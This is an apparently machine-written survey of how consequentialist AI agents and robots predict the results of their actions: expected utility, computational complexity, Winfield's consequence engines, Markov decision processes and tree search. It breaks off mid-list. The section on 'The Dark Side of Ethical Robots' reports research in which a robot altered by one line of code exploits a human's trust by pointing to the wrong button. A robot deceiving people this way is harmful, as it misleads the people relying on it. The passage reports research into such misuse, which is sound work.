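# How Consequentialist AI Agents Predict the Results of Their Actions: Simulation, Game Theory and the Limits of Computation

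## What a consequentialist agent has to work out

Consequentialism is the view that whether an action is right depends only on its consequences. On the usual version, the right act is the available one with the best consequences. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, divides the view into the claim that people can rank states of affairs from better to worse without any notion of right action, and the claim that this ranking is all they need to explain why an act is right or wrong. Consequentialists disagree about the ranking. Utilitarians rank states of affairs by overall well-being, which some understand as pleasure and others as the satisfaction of preferences. Deontologists hold instead that an act can be wrong in itself, for instance because it breaks a promise. Elizabeth Anscombe coined the name "consequentialism" in 1958, though Jeremy Bentham was defending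 the utilitarian version in 1789.

A consequentialist agent ranks its actions only by the value of the outcomes it expects from them. It can value any kind of outcome. A charity that sends its money wherever it expects to save the most lives is a consequentialist agent, and so is a chess program that scores each move only by the chance of winning. The agent has to rely on expectations because it can't observe an action's results before taking it. Many philosophers treat consequentialism as a standard for judging whether actions are right, not as a method for choosing them, but anyone who builds a machine has to give it some method of choosing.

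Attempts to build such machines belong to machine ethics, a field that took shape around 2005. That year researchers held a first symposium on the subject, and Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described how a program could compute the right act under hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that one should always do whatever produces the most pleasure net of pain. Many of the methods are older. Game theorists have studied choices whose results depend on what other people choose since the 1940s, and researchers in automated planning have written programs that look for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal since the 1960s.

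### The four steps

Whatever the agent values, it has the same four things to do:

1. List the candidate actions, which are the actions it will compare before it chooses.
2. Predict what each candidate action would lead to. Whatever the agent uses for this, be it a set of physical equations or a neural network, is its outcome model.
3. Put a value on each predicted outcome.
4. Choose an action on the basis of those values.

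Predictions are rarely certain, so an outcome model usually gives several possible outcomes for an action, each with a probability. The standard way to turn these into a single score is expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. For an action $a$,

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,V(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $V(o)$ is the value of that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

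Suppose a delivery robot is looking for a quicker route, and its designers measure value in minutes saved. Action A is a shortcut through a courtyard. With probability 0.8 the gate is open and the robot saves 4 minutes; with probability 0.2 the gate is locked and the robot loses 2. Action B is a side street that saves 2 minutes for certain. The expected utility of A is

$$0.2\times(-2)+0.8\times 4=2.8$$

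and that of B is 2. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore takes the courtyard. An agent that guards against the worst case takes the side street, because the worst result there is a saving of 2 minutes and the worst result in the courtyard is a loss of 2. Both agents are consequentialist, and they differ only at step 4.

The worst-case rule has some appeal where a bad outcome would be ruinous, but an agent using expected utility can also allow for ruin if its designers give that outcome a low enough value. If a locked gate meant a spoiled delivery, and they scored that below −6, expected utility would favour the side street too. The worst-case rule is also too cautious because it ignores probabilities. The robot would avoid the courtyard even if it found the gate locked one day in a million. Most work on artificial agents uses expected utility.

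### Why prediction is the hard step

Once the outcomes have scores, choosing from a short list is easy, because a computer can find the largest number by reading through the list once. Philosophers may disagree about how to value outcomes, but after the designers have settled on a scale, calculating the values is often quick. Most of the difficulty lies in prediction. The robot in the example has to estimate the 0.8 chance that the gate is unlocked, and its choice depends on that estimate, since the courtyard is the better route only if the chance of a locked gate is below one in three. A robot that puts the chance of a locked gate at 0.2 when it is really 0.4 will still take the courtyard, even though the true expected value of that route is 1.6, which is lower than that of the side street.

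Outcomes also have further effects. A few minutes saved in the morning may mean a fuller battery at noon and one more delivery in the evening. The agent has to stop predicting at some point, and its horizon is how far ahead it predicts, in steps or in time.

Other agents make prediction harder still. Della Foresta describes two self-driving cars that can communicate, travelling in adjacent lanes of a crowded motorway. Car A carries five people and car B carries one. A third vehicle, which is not self-driving, careens onto the road and is about to hit A. Della Foresta expects harm to more than five people if A holds its course, brakes or accelerates, because other cars are close in front and behind. If B drives itself off the road, however, A can swerve into the empty lane, and perhaps only B's occupant comes to harm. Two cars with the same impartial values would settle on that plan. But if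 the manufacturer has programmed B always to protect its own passenger, because such a car may be easier to sell, B stays in its lane and A loses its best option.

Della Foresta concludes from the case that consequentialism always gives a definite right action that a computer can derive, but the figures in the example do not quite support this. If B refuses to move, the harm is listed as "more than five" whether A holds its course or brakes, so A has no reason to prefer either until it can predict the pile-up in more detail.

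According to a well-known objection, a consequentialist machine would need so much data that it would have to be virtually omniscient. Della Foresta replies that less is morally relevant than this objection implies. The machine only has to do as well as a human being, and people manage with rules of thumb, such as focusing on their immediate surroundings and giving little weight to the distant future. This is a fair answer to a demand for perfect knowledge, but it leaves open how much computing this more limited prediction would take and whether the consequences the machine ignores are really the ones that matter least.

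### Two ways of predicting

Skids and collisions follow physical regularities, so the agent can predict them by simulation, running its outcome model forward step by step to see what an action would lead to. The roboticist Alan Winfield uses the term "consequence engine" for a simulator inside a robot that tests the robot's next possible actions. Simulation can work just as well for events that follow other kinds of regularities, such as the spread of a disease or the flow of commuters through a station, provided the outcome model is accurate enough.

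Predicting what B will do is a different sort of problem, because B's decision depends on what it expects of A, and A's decision depends on what it expects of B. If A tries to simulate B, the simulation has to contain B's prediction of A, which has to contain A's prediction of B, and so on without end. A can use game theory to avoid following that chain. It writes down what every combination of choices would be worth to each party, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. To use this method, A has to assume, roughly, that B knows what it wants and is competent at getting it.

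An agent can also combine simulation with game theory. It fills in the table by simulating every pair of manoeuvres, such as A swerving while B stays, and then uses game theory to narrow down which pairs to expect. If each car has three possible manoeuvres, filling in the table takes nine simulations for two cars, 59,049 for ten and nearly 3.5 billion for twenty.

### How the cost of computing grows

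Because of jumps like that one, computer scientists usually care less about how long a program takes on one problem than about how quickly the time grows with the problem's size. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays within a fixed power of the size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It is exponential if each addition to the problem multiplies the work, as with $2^n$. An agent that tries every combination of $n$ yes-or-no decisions has to check $2^n$ combinations. The table compares this with a method that takes $n^3$ steps, on a computer that handles a billion steps or combinations a second.

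| Size $n$ | Time for $n^3$ steps | Time for $2^n$ combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millionth of a second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 30 | 27 millionths of a second | 1.1 seconds |
| 50 | 125 millionths of a second | 13 days |
| 60 | 216 millionths of a second | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little with the right-hand column. In the same amount of time, a computer a thousand times faster can solve a problem ten times as large with the $n^3$ method, but can handle only ten more decisions with exhaustive search.

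A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. This is a rough guide to what is practical. A method that takes $n^{100}$ steps on a problem of size $n$ is polynomial but too slow to use. Exhaustive search takes exponential time, but it is fast enough for an agent that never has more than ten decisions to make.

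Work on planning and games uses several labels for problems that are harder than this, or that seem to be:

- A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.
- A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is among the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
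- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, whatever time and memory it has.

Undecidability is an unconditional limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. NP-hardness, by contrast, implies intractability only if P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P differs from NP, PSPACE-complete problems are also intractable, but they might be intractable even if the two classes are equal.

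Finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use Sudoku as an example. Filling in the grid can be painstaking, but checking a finished one takes seconds. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, where the task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

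### Where P versus NP stands

Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. Fortnow, writing on 3 December, believes that P differs from NP and does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Most computer scientists share the belief, but some are less sure that a proof will take that long. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P differs from NP at 96 per cent on 24 November, and Basu and Sabin quote him writing the next day that a proof "is not far".

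Aaronson's figure had been 97 per cent until October, when AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis held that every method for solving it takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is of the order of $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, so its running time grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed but still faster than any polynomial. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

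The refutation changes almost nothing for a planning agent. It brings no faster method for the Traveling Salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a list of cities), which is much closer than 3-SAT to what such an agent does. It also doesn't help with 3-SAT in practice. Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the best bound is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input of that size.

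Aaronson went back up by a point after 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They proved that nobody can compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of entries in a square table of numbers, with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do more with their inputs than add and multiply them.

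Even a proof that settled whether P equals NP might matter less to an agent's designer than one would expect. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP but the algorithm be too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while existing solvers still work well on the problems people care about. NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P differs from NP, every fast method for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare. In Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), Fortnow recalls that early personal computers were often too slow for the problems he gave them, and remarks that students today have to search for a problem that is too hard for their computers.

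## Simulating each action before taking it

An agent with only a few candidate actions can simulate them all. Winfield's consequence engine does this once or twice a second. It runs alongside a robot's ordinary controller, the program that steers the robot towards its goal and around obstacles. Without the engine, the robot can still drive well, but it can find out what an action leads to only by taking it.

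### The loop

Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, sets out the engine's cycle:

1. A tracking system locates the robot and the objects around it, and measures the speed and direction of anything that moves. The engine copies this situation into a simulator.
2. The simulator runs one candidate action for a fixed time. The simulated robot has a copy of the real robot's controller, so it reacts to obstacles as the real one would.
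3. The engine records where everyone ended up and whether anyone collided with something or fell.
4. It resets the simulator to the starting situation and runs the next candidate action, until it has tried them all.
5. An evaluator scores the recorded outcomes and passes the acceptable actions to the controller, which picks whichever of them best serves its task.

Suppose the robot has a wall on its left and a hole straight ahead. It can move forward to the left, straight ahead or to the right, or stand still. In the simulator, it hits the wall if it goes left and falls into the hole if it goes straight. The engine allows the other two actions, and the controller chooses right because standing still would bring the robot no closer to its destination. In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield calls the engine a governor because it rules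 out actions and leaves the controller to choose among the rest.

Winfield argues that a governor of this kind can't make a robot less safe. If the engine wrongly blocks a safe action, the robot is only more cautious. If the engine wrongly allows a dangerous action, the robot does what it might have done without the governor. But the engine can make both mistakes in the same cycle. If it blocks a safe right turn and allows a dangerous left turn, a controller that would have turned right may have to turn left.

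### Putting the human first

In another version of the example, there is no wall and a woman is walking towards the hole. Winfield scores each simulated outcome for danger, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), once for the robot and once for the human. A slow collision scores 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |
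| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |

A robot programmed to protect only itself would go left or stand still, but Winfield's rule puts the human's safety first. If she is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it allows only the actions with the lowest danger score for her, which here means going ahead right and bumping into her.

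Adding up the two danger scores would lead to the same choice in this case, because going right totals 8 and the alternatives total 10 or 20. But if the collision had a danger of 7 for the robot instead of 4, going right would total 11, and a robot that minimised the total would stand still and let the woman fall. Under Winfield's rule it would still go right. However, a rule that always ranks the human first can be too strict. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield suggest in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) that a robot might be justified in moving a little too close to a person if this saved it from destruction, and such a rule can't allow for that.

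The human-first rule also weakens the argument that the engine can't do any harm. When the engine passes only one action, the controller must take it. If the simulator has misjudged the woman's path, the robot will leave its route to run into someone who was in no danger.

A robot with this rule is a consequentialist agent. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who agreed that the robot takes one kind of moral consideration into account but did not go so far as to say that it picks the right action all things considered. Winfield starts with consequences because a simulator can estimate them, and it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue.

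### The simulation budget

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, put the engine on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. Their simulator, an open-source program named Stage, ran at about 600 times real time, and the engine repeated its loop every 0.5 seconds. It could therefore simulate 300 seconds of movement in each cycle. They set the horizon at 10 seconds, enough for the robot to travel up to a metre, which left room for

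$$\frac{600\times 0.5}{10}=30$$

candidate actions. They spent the whole budget on a grid of six by five destinations covering one square metre around the hole and the robot's goal. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, so a grid of the same spacing across all of it would have needed about four times as many.

The designer can instead use the 300 seconds to simulate 15 actions for 20 seconds each. The engine runs each action only once, so it treats the predicted outcome as certain. To estimate the probabilities that expected utility requires, it would have to run each action several times with small variations. With ten 10-second runs per action, it could compare only three actions.

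A more detailed simulator would use up the available computing time much sooner. Winfield cites ECCE-Robot, a humanoid with a body modelled on human anatomy, whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. At that speed, simulating one action 10 seconds ahead takes 40 seconds. But with too little detail, the predictions stop matching what the robot would really do. Winfield suggests a simulator that adjusts its level of detail to the hazard, but calls building one a substantial research challenge.

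### One human, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second e-puck stood in for the human. It could avoid obstacles at close range, but it drove straight towards the hole, which it couldn't sense. The robot with the engine had its own goal on the far side. It relied on a motion-capture system for each robot's position and on a laptop, linked by Wi-Fi, to run the simulator.

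On its own, the robot avoided the hole in every run. When a second robot was present as a proxy human, the first robot rescued it every time by leaving its own route and driving into the second robot's path. The second robot's obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and the first robot continued to its goal.

The researchers then added a second proxy human at the same distance from the hole. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield gives the results of 33 runs:

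| Proxy humans rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The robot had enough time to rescue at least one of them. In the videos of the failures, Winfield saw it start towards one proxy human, turn towards the other almost immediately, and lose so much time switching that it reached neither. It did better when small differences in starting time or position put one proxy human in danger slightly before the other. In three runs it rescued one proxy human quickly enough to reach the other.

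The robot switches because the engine simulates it carrying out one action for the full 10 seconds, but then chooses again after half a second. The simulated robot has a copy of the controller but not of the engine, so the engine can't predict its own changes of course. A robot that picked one of the two at random and stuck to its choice would probably have done better.

Winfield programmed no rule for choosing between the two, partly because he thought ethicists should write such a rule and partly to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. But even without such a rule, the robot could have avoided many of its failures by choosing arbitrarily and keeping to its choice. Designers have several ways to make an agent do this.

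### Humanoid robots that take orders

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) repeated the single rescue with two humanoid NAO robots and added spoken orders. They call the engine an Ethical Layer and divide it into a Simulation Module, which predicts where the robot and the human will end up, and an Evaluation Module, which scores that prediction.

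The arena contained two small tables, A and B, and the experimenters declared one of them dangerous. About once a second, the layer inferred from the proxy human's gaze which table it was heading for. It then compared up to five candidate actions: going to A, to B, or to one of three points on the human's predicted path. In the simulation, both robots walked in straight lines and stopped if they came within half a metre of each other.

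Vanderelst and Winfield measured safety by the predicted final distance $d$ from the dangerous table, in metres:

$$S(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

This gives a safety of 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If an action left the human with a safety of 0.75 or less, which means within about 36 centimetres of the table, the action's score was only the human's safety. Otherwise the score depended on the robot's own safety and whether it was following an order.

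They chose this scoring to imitate Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must protect humans first, obey orders second and preserve itself third. Four experiments tested the order of priority:

| Dangerous table | Proxy human | Order to robot | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Stands still | None | Gave up its original goal, B, and went to A |
| B | Stands still | Go to B | Went to B |
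| A | Walks towards A | None | Blocked the human's path, then went to B |
| A | Walks towards A | Go to B | Blocked the human's path, then went to B as ordered |

Vanderelst and Winfield treated obedience, which looks more like a duty, as a matter of consequences by assuming that the human prefers to have their orders followed, so disobedience makes the outcome worse. The rest of their model of the human was just as basic, and they expect that a good enough model may be the hardest part of such a robot to build.

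The layer changed course only if the best action beat the next best by at least 0.2, a margin meant to prevent needless switching. The margin failed to prevent it when Winfield's group repeated the dilemma with two proxy humans. Winfield (2018) reports in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* that the NAO robot turned from one to the other in three of five trials, and calls it "pathologically indecisive".

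### A crowded corridor

In the rescue experiments, the engine had at most two other robots to predict. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, had an e-puck cross a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide while five other robots moved around. The e-puck was supposed to stay at least 22 centimetres away from them. For comparison, they also ran it without the engine, so that it headed straight for the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors picked up something a few centimetres away. They did 54 runs of each kind with real robots and 88 in simulation.

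| Average per run | Real, no engine | Real, with engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot too close | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Simulations per cycle | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

The engine cut the share of its time that the real robot spent too close to another robot by more than 90 per cent, but the robot took 61 per cent longer and travelled 37 per cent further. In the simulated runs, the engine predicted the world with the same simulator that was running it, so its predictions were almost exact. The difference between 0.3 and 2.0 per cent is a rough measure of how much simulator error worsened the results on real hardware. Conditions were still favourable in the real-robot runs, because motion capture gave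 the engine accurate positions and its simulator contained the other robots' actual control program, which would not be available for human pedestrians.

The robot needed only about nine simulations a cycle because Blum and colleagues restricted what it simulated. It ignored destinations and robots outside an area of attention around itself. It also varied how far ahead it simulated each action, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If the engine predicted that an action was safe, it simulated that action 50 per cent further ahead in the next cycle. If it predicted danger, it cut the horizon by 20 per cent and ran the simulation again at once.

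Blum and colleagues shortened the horizon after a warning because, in a crowded corridor, almost every action leads to a close encounter if the engine simulates far enough ahead, and a robot that ruled out all of them would never move. When the horizon drops from 12 seconds to 9.6, the engine no longer sees a collision predicted 11 seconds ahead. But a distant danger is also the least certain one, and the engine checks again half a second later.

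### When both robots predict

In nearly all of these experiments only one robot had an engine. Winfield's overview also describes five runs in which two robots with engines approached each other head-on. Each simulated the other as moving straight ahead unless something got in its way. In four runs they passed without trouble. In the other, both turned at the same moment into each other's path and sidestepped back and forth, as people sometimes do on a pavement, before getting past. Neither engine accounted for the other robot also predicting and reacting, and a faster simulator wouldn't fix that omission. Five runs are too few to show how often this happens.

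Simulation can also help a robot work out what another robot is trying to do. In another experiment, one robot watched another take a detour to its goal and then imitated it. If the direct route had been open, the observer copied the detour, because simulating the alternatives showed that the other robot could have gone straight. If an obstacle had blocked the direct route, the observer treated the detour as necessary and went straight to the goal.

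### What a proof can cover

Trials cover only the situations the experimenters set up, so Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a form that a model checker could examine. A model checker works through every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property always holds.

Since this requires a finite number of situations, Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a human never fell in if the robot registered both that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. Human 1 never fell in, but human 2 fell in with a probability of 0.719.

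The reason was the robot's first move. The robot went to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, before either human was close enough to the hole to count as in danger. The hole then lay between the robot and human 2. Because the engine simulates a single action, it could not predict that this move would leave the robot unable to help one step later. To predict that, it would have had to search through sequences of actions.

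Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine's selection rule without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falling into the hole, the robot falling into the hole, the human colliding with something, and the robot colliding with something. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four. The checker went through them all and confirmed that the engine never selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole unless every other action is also predicted to do so.

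This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only how the engine ranks predictions, so the same proof would hold even if the simulator were always wrong.

### The same predictions put to harmful use

Separating prediction from evaluation made that proof possible, and it also lets a designer change a robot's values without modifying its simulator. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that changing those values for the worse takes little work. They had two NAO robots play a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two buttons on the floor replaced the cups. One robot stood in for a human who did not know which button was correct, and the other acted as an assistant that knew.

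The assistant had five candidate actions, which were to do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. Its simulator extrapolated the human's path and assumed that the human would go wherever the assistant pointed. For each action the evaluation module then calculated two scores, $q_h$ for the human and $q_e$ for the assistant, which were close to 1 for ending up well away from the wrong button and close to 0 for ending up on it. The three versions of the assistant differed by a single line of code, which set the value that it maximised:

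| Version | Value maximised | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_h$ | Pointed out the correct button if the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | $q_e$ | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | $-q_h$ | Pointed to the wrong button if the human headed for the correct one |

Suppose the human is walking towards the correct button. Both versions of the assistant predict that $q_h$ will be about 1 if the assistant does nothing and about 0.08 if it points to the wrong button. Both also assume that the human trusts the assistant. The ethical version does nothing. The aggressive version scores the two outcomes at −1 and −0.08, so it exploits that trust by pointing to the wrong button.

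Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers can't prevent such misuse on their own, and that without legislation the development of ethical robots will add to the risk. The experiment supports the first claim well, since anyone who can edit the evaluation line can reverse the robot's behaviour. It supports the second less well, because manufacturers need similar simulators for robots that merely avoid collisions, so much of what a harmful robot needs would exist even if nobody worked on ethical ones. Ethical robots may still add to the danger through their models of what people want and fear, which a robot that only steers around people doesn't need.

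### Later governors

Designers continue to put a separate checking layer between a robot's controller and its motors. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) group their own proposal with these designs, as they do GRACE, a recent design that separates reasoning about obligations from pursuing goals. They object that consequence engines judge single actions or short plans, although small violations can add up to something unacceptable over a long run.

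Their basic filter takes the action $u_{\text{base}}$ that the controller proposes and replaces it with the action $u$ that minimises

$$\|u-u_{\text{base}}\|^2+\eta\,\Psi(u)$$

Here $\Psi(u)$ is a weighted sum of the norm violations that the action involves in the current state, and $\eta$ sets how heavily they count. Suppose a controller proposes driving at 1 metre per second where the limit is 0.6, and $\Psi$ is the excess speed. With $\eta=0.4$, the filter slows the robot to 0.8, which is still over the limit. It slows the robot to 0.6 only if $\eta$ is at least 0.8. A consequence engine can block a forbidden action outright, but this filter compromises between the proposed action and the norms, so the robot will speed if the designer sets $\eta$ too low.

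In this form the filter considers only the current step. To deal with violations that build up, Batzorig and colleagues extend it to a horizon of $H$ steps, over which the agent maximises the expected total of its task rewards minus its weighted violations. The agent then has to predict the situation at each step, which depends on its earlier actions.

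## Searching through sequences of actions

An agent that judges each action by its immediate result will turn down any step that makes things worse before they get better. Suppose a delivery robot has two hours of work left and a low battery. In the first hour it can make a short delivery, worth 2 points, or recharge, which loses 1 point. In the second hour it can make another short delivery or attempt a long round worth 8 points. With a full battery, it completes the long round nine times in ten and loses 1 point if it fails. With a low battery, it completes the round only one time in five and loses 4 points if it fails, because somebody has to fetch it.

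If the robot looks only one hour ahead, it makes the short delivery. Recharging would be better, but the robot can see this only by considering what it could do afterwards. The robot on Dennis and colleagues' grid made a similar mistake when it went to a safe corner and could no longer reach the second human.

### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of:

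- a set of states $s$ that the world can be in
- a set of actions $a$
- the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each such step, which can be negative
- a horizon of $H$ steps.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as how much charge the battery has left.

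Because chance affects what happens, a fixed list of actions isn't enough. The agent needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state and time. Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s how to find the best one by working backwards from the horizon. The value of being in state $s$ at time $t$ is

$$V(s,t)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+V(s',t+1)\bigr]$$

with $V(s,H)=0$. In the second hour, a robot with a full battery expects $0.9\times 8-0.1\times 1=7.1$ points from the long round, so its state is worth 7.1. With a low battery the long round is worth $0.2\times 8-0.8\times 4=-1.6$, so the robot would make the short delivery, and its state is worth 2. In the first hour, recharging is therefore worth $-1+7.1=6.1$ and the short delivery $2+2=4$.

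This method calculates a value for every state, and there may be far too many of them. Ten robots that can each stand on any of 100 squares give $10^{20}$ states. The agent can instead search forwards from the present situation and consider only the states it could reach from there.

### When the agent can't see the state

In an MDP the agent always knows what state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops this assumption. The agent receives observations that depend on the state, and keeps a belief, which gives a probability $b(s)$ to each state it might be in. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

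$$b'(s')\propto P(o\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The robot choosing between a courtyard and a side street put the chance of a locked gate at 0.2. Suppose it can first look at the gate with a poor camera, in which 90 per cent of locked gates and 30 per cent of unlocked ones appear shut. If the gate appears shut, the chance that it is locked rises to $0.18/(0.18+0.24)=0.43$, and the side street becomes the better route. Looking first saves 3.04 minutes on average, against 2.8 for taking the courtyard without looking. Looking is therefore worthwhile if it takes no more than 14 seconds, even though it brings the robot no closer to its destination.

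### How the search tree grows

A forward search produces a tree. The present state is the root, each candidate action is a branch, and every state that follows has branches of its own. Winfield's robot compared 30 actions by simulating each for 10 seconds. To compare sequences of three such actions, it would have to simulate

$$30+30^2+30^3=27{,}930$$

ten-second segments. At 600 times real time this takes almost eight minutes, and the robot had half a second. If each action could also turn out in five different ways, there would be about 3.4 million segments and the search would take nearly 16 hours.

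Hidden states make the tree even larger, because it must also branch on every observation the agent might receive. *DESPOT* (2016) describes this growth in possible histories as the "curse of history". Merging branches that reach the same state can make the tree smaller. If the agent can reach only a thousand states, no level of the merged tree needs more than a thousand entries. In most other cases, the agent has to leave part of the tree unexplored.

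### Random rollouts

The way to do this that takes the least computation is to simulate a candidate action, follow it with random actions up to the horizon, and repeat. The agent then takes the action whose rollouts had the highest average total. The computation grows only in proportion to the horizon, and more rollouts make the averages more precise.

However, the averages converge to what an action is worth to an agent that acts randomly afterwards. Suppose that with a full battery the delivery robot had to pick one of five long rounds, four of which earned nothing. Random rollouts would average $-1+7.1/5=0.42$ points for recharging and 2.2 for the short delivery, which could be followed by a short or a long trip. The robot would wrongly choose the short delivery, however many rollouts it ran.

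### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this error by choosing the best action at every level of the tree and sampling only the outcomes. Their algorithm needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward. It then works as follows:

1. From the present state, simulate each of the $k$ actions $C$ times.
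2. Do the same from each of the resulting states, and continue to depth $H$.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Working back up, value each action at its reward plus the average value of its $C$ sampled next states, and each state at the value of its best action.

The number of simulator calls grows as $(kC)^H$, regardless of how many states the world has. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand voters estimates the average opinion about as accurately in a large country as in a small one.

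Kearns and colleagues proved that the resulting policy comes within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. The guarantee covers tasks with no fixed end, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, their formulas give a depth of 101 and more than 8 trillion samples per action, or over $10^{1300}$ simulator calls for one decision. Sampling less at deeper levels reduces the running time to roughly its square root, which is still far too long to be practical. An agent can run the algorithm with far fewer samples and a much smaller depth, but then it loses the guarantee.

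No algorithm can avoid the exponential growth in general. Kearns and colleagues consider a tree of depth $H$ with two actions at each state and a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. The states before the leaf give no information about where the reward is, so a planner that has only the simulator needs on the order of $2^H$ calls to find it.

Planning is easier when different actions often lead to similar situations, as they do in many real problems. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) takes advantage of this by drawing one shared set of $C$ states for each time step and using it to evaluate every action. The planner weights each sampled state $s'$ by $p(s'\mid s,a)/q(s')$, where $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability density of reaching $s'$ by taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $q(s')$ is the density with which the planner drew $s'$. With 5 actions, 100 samples and 10 steps,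 ordinary sparse sampling needs about $10^{27}$ simulator calls, while the shared version needs about half a million weighted terms.

Lev-Yehudi and Indelman proved that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with the horizon if the actions' possible outcomes overlap enough with the shared samples. The hidden-leaf tree doesn't meet this condition because each action leads to a different state. The planner also needs exact or approximate densities, which a plain simulator doesn't supply.

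### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds its tree one run at a time and uses the earlier runs to decide where to look next. Each run has four stages, as Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017) explain in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*:

1. Selection: starting at the root, follow the most promising actions down to the edge of the tree.
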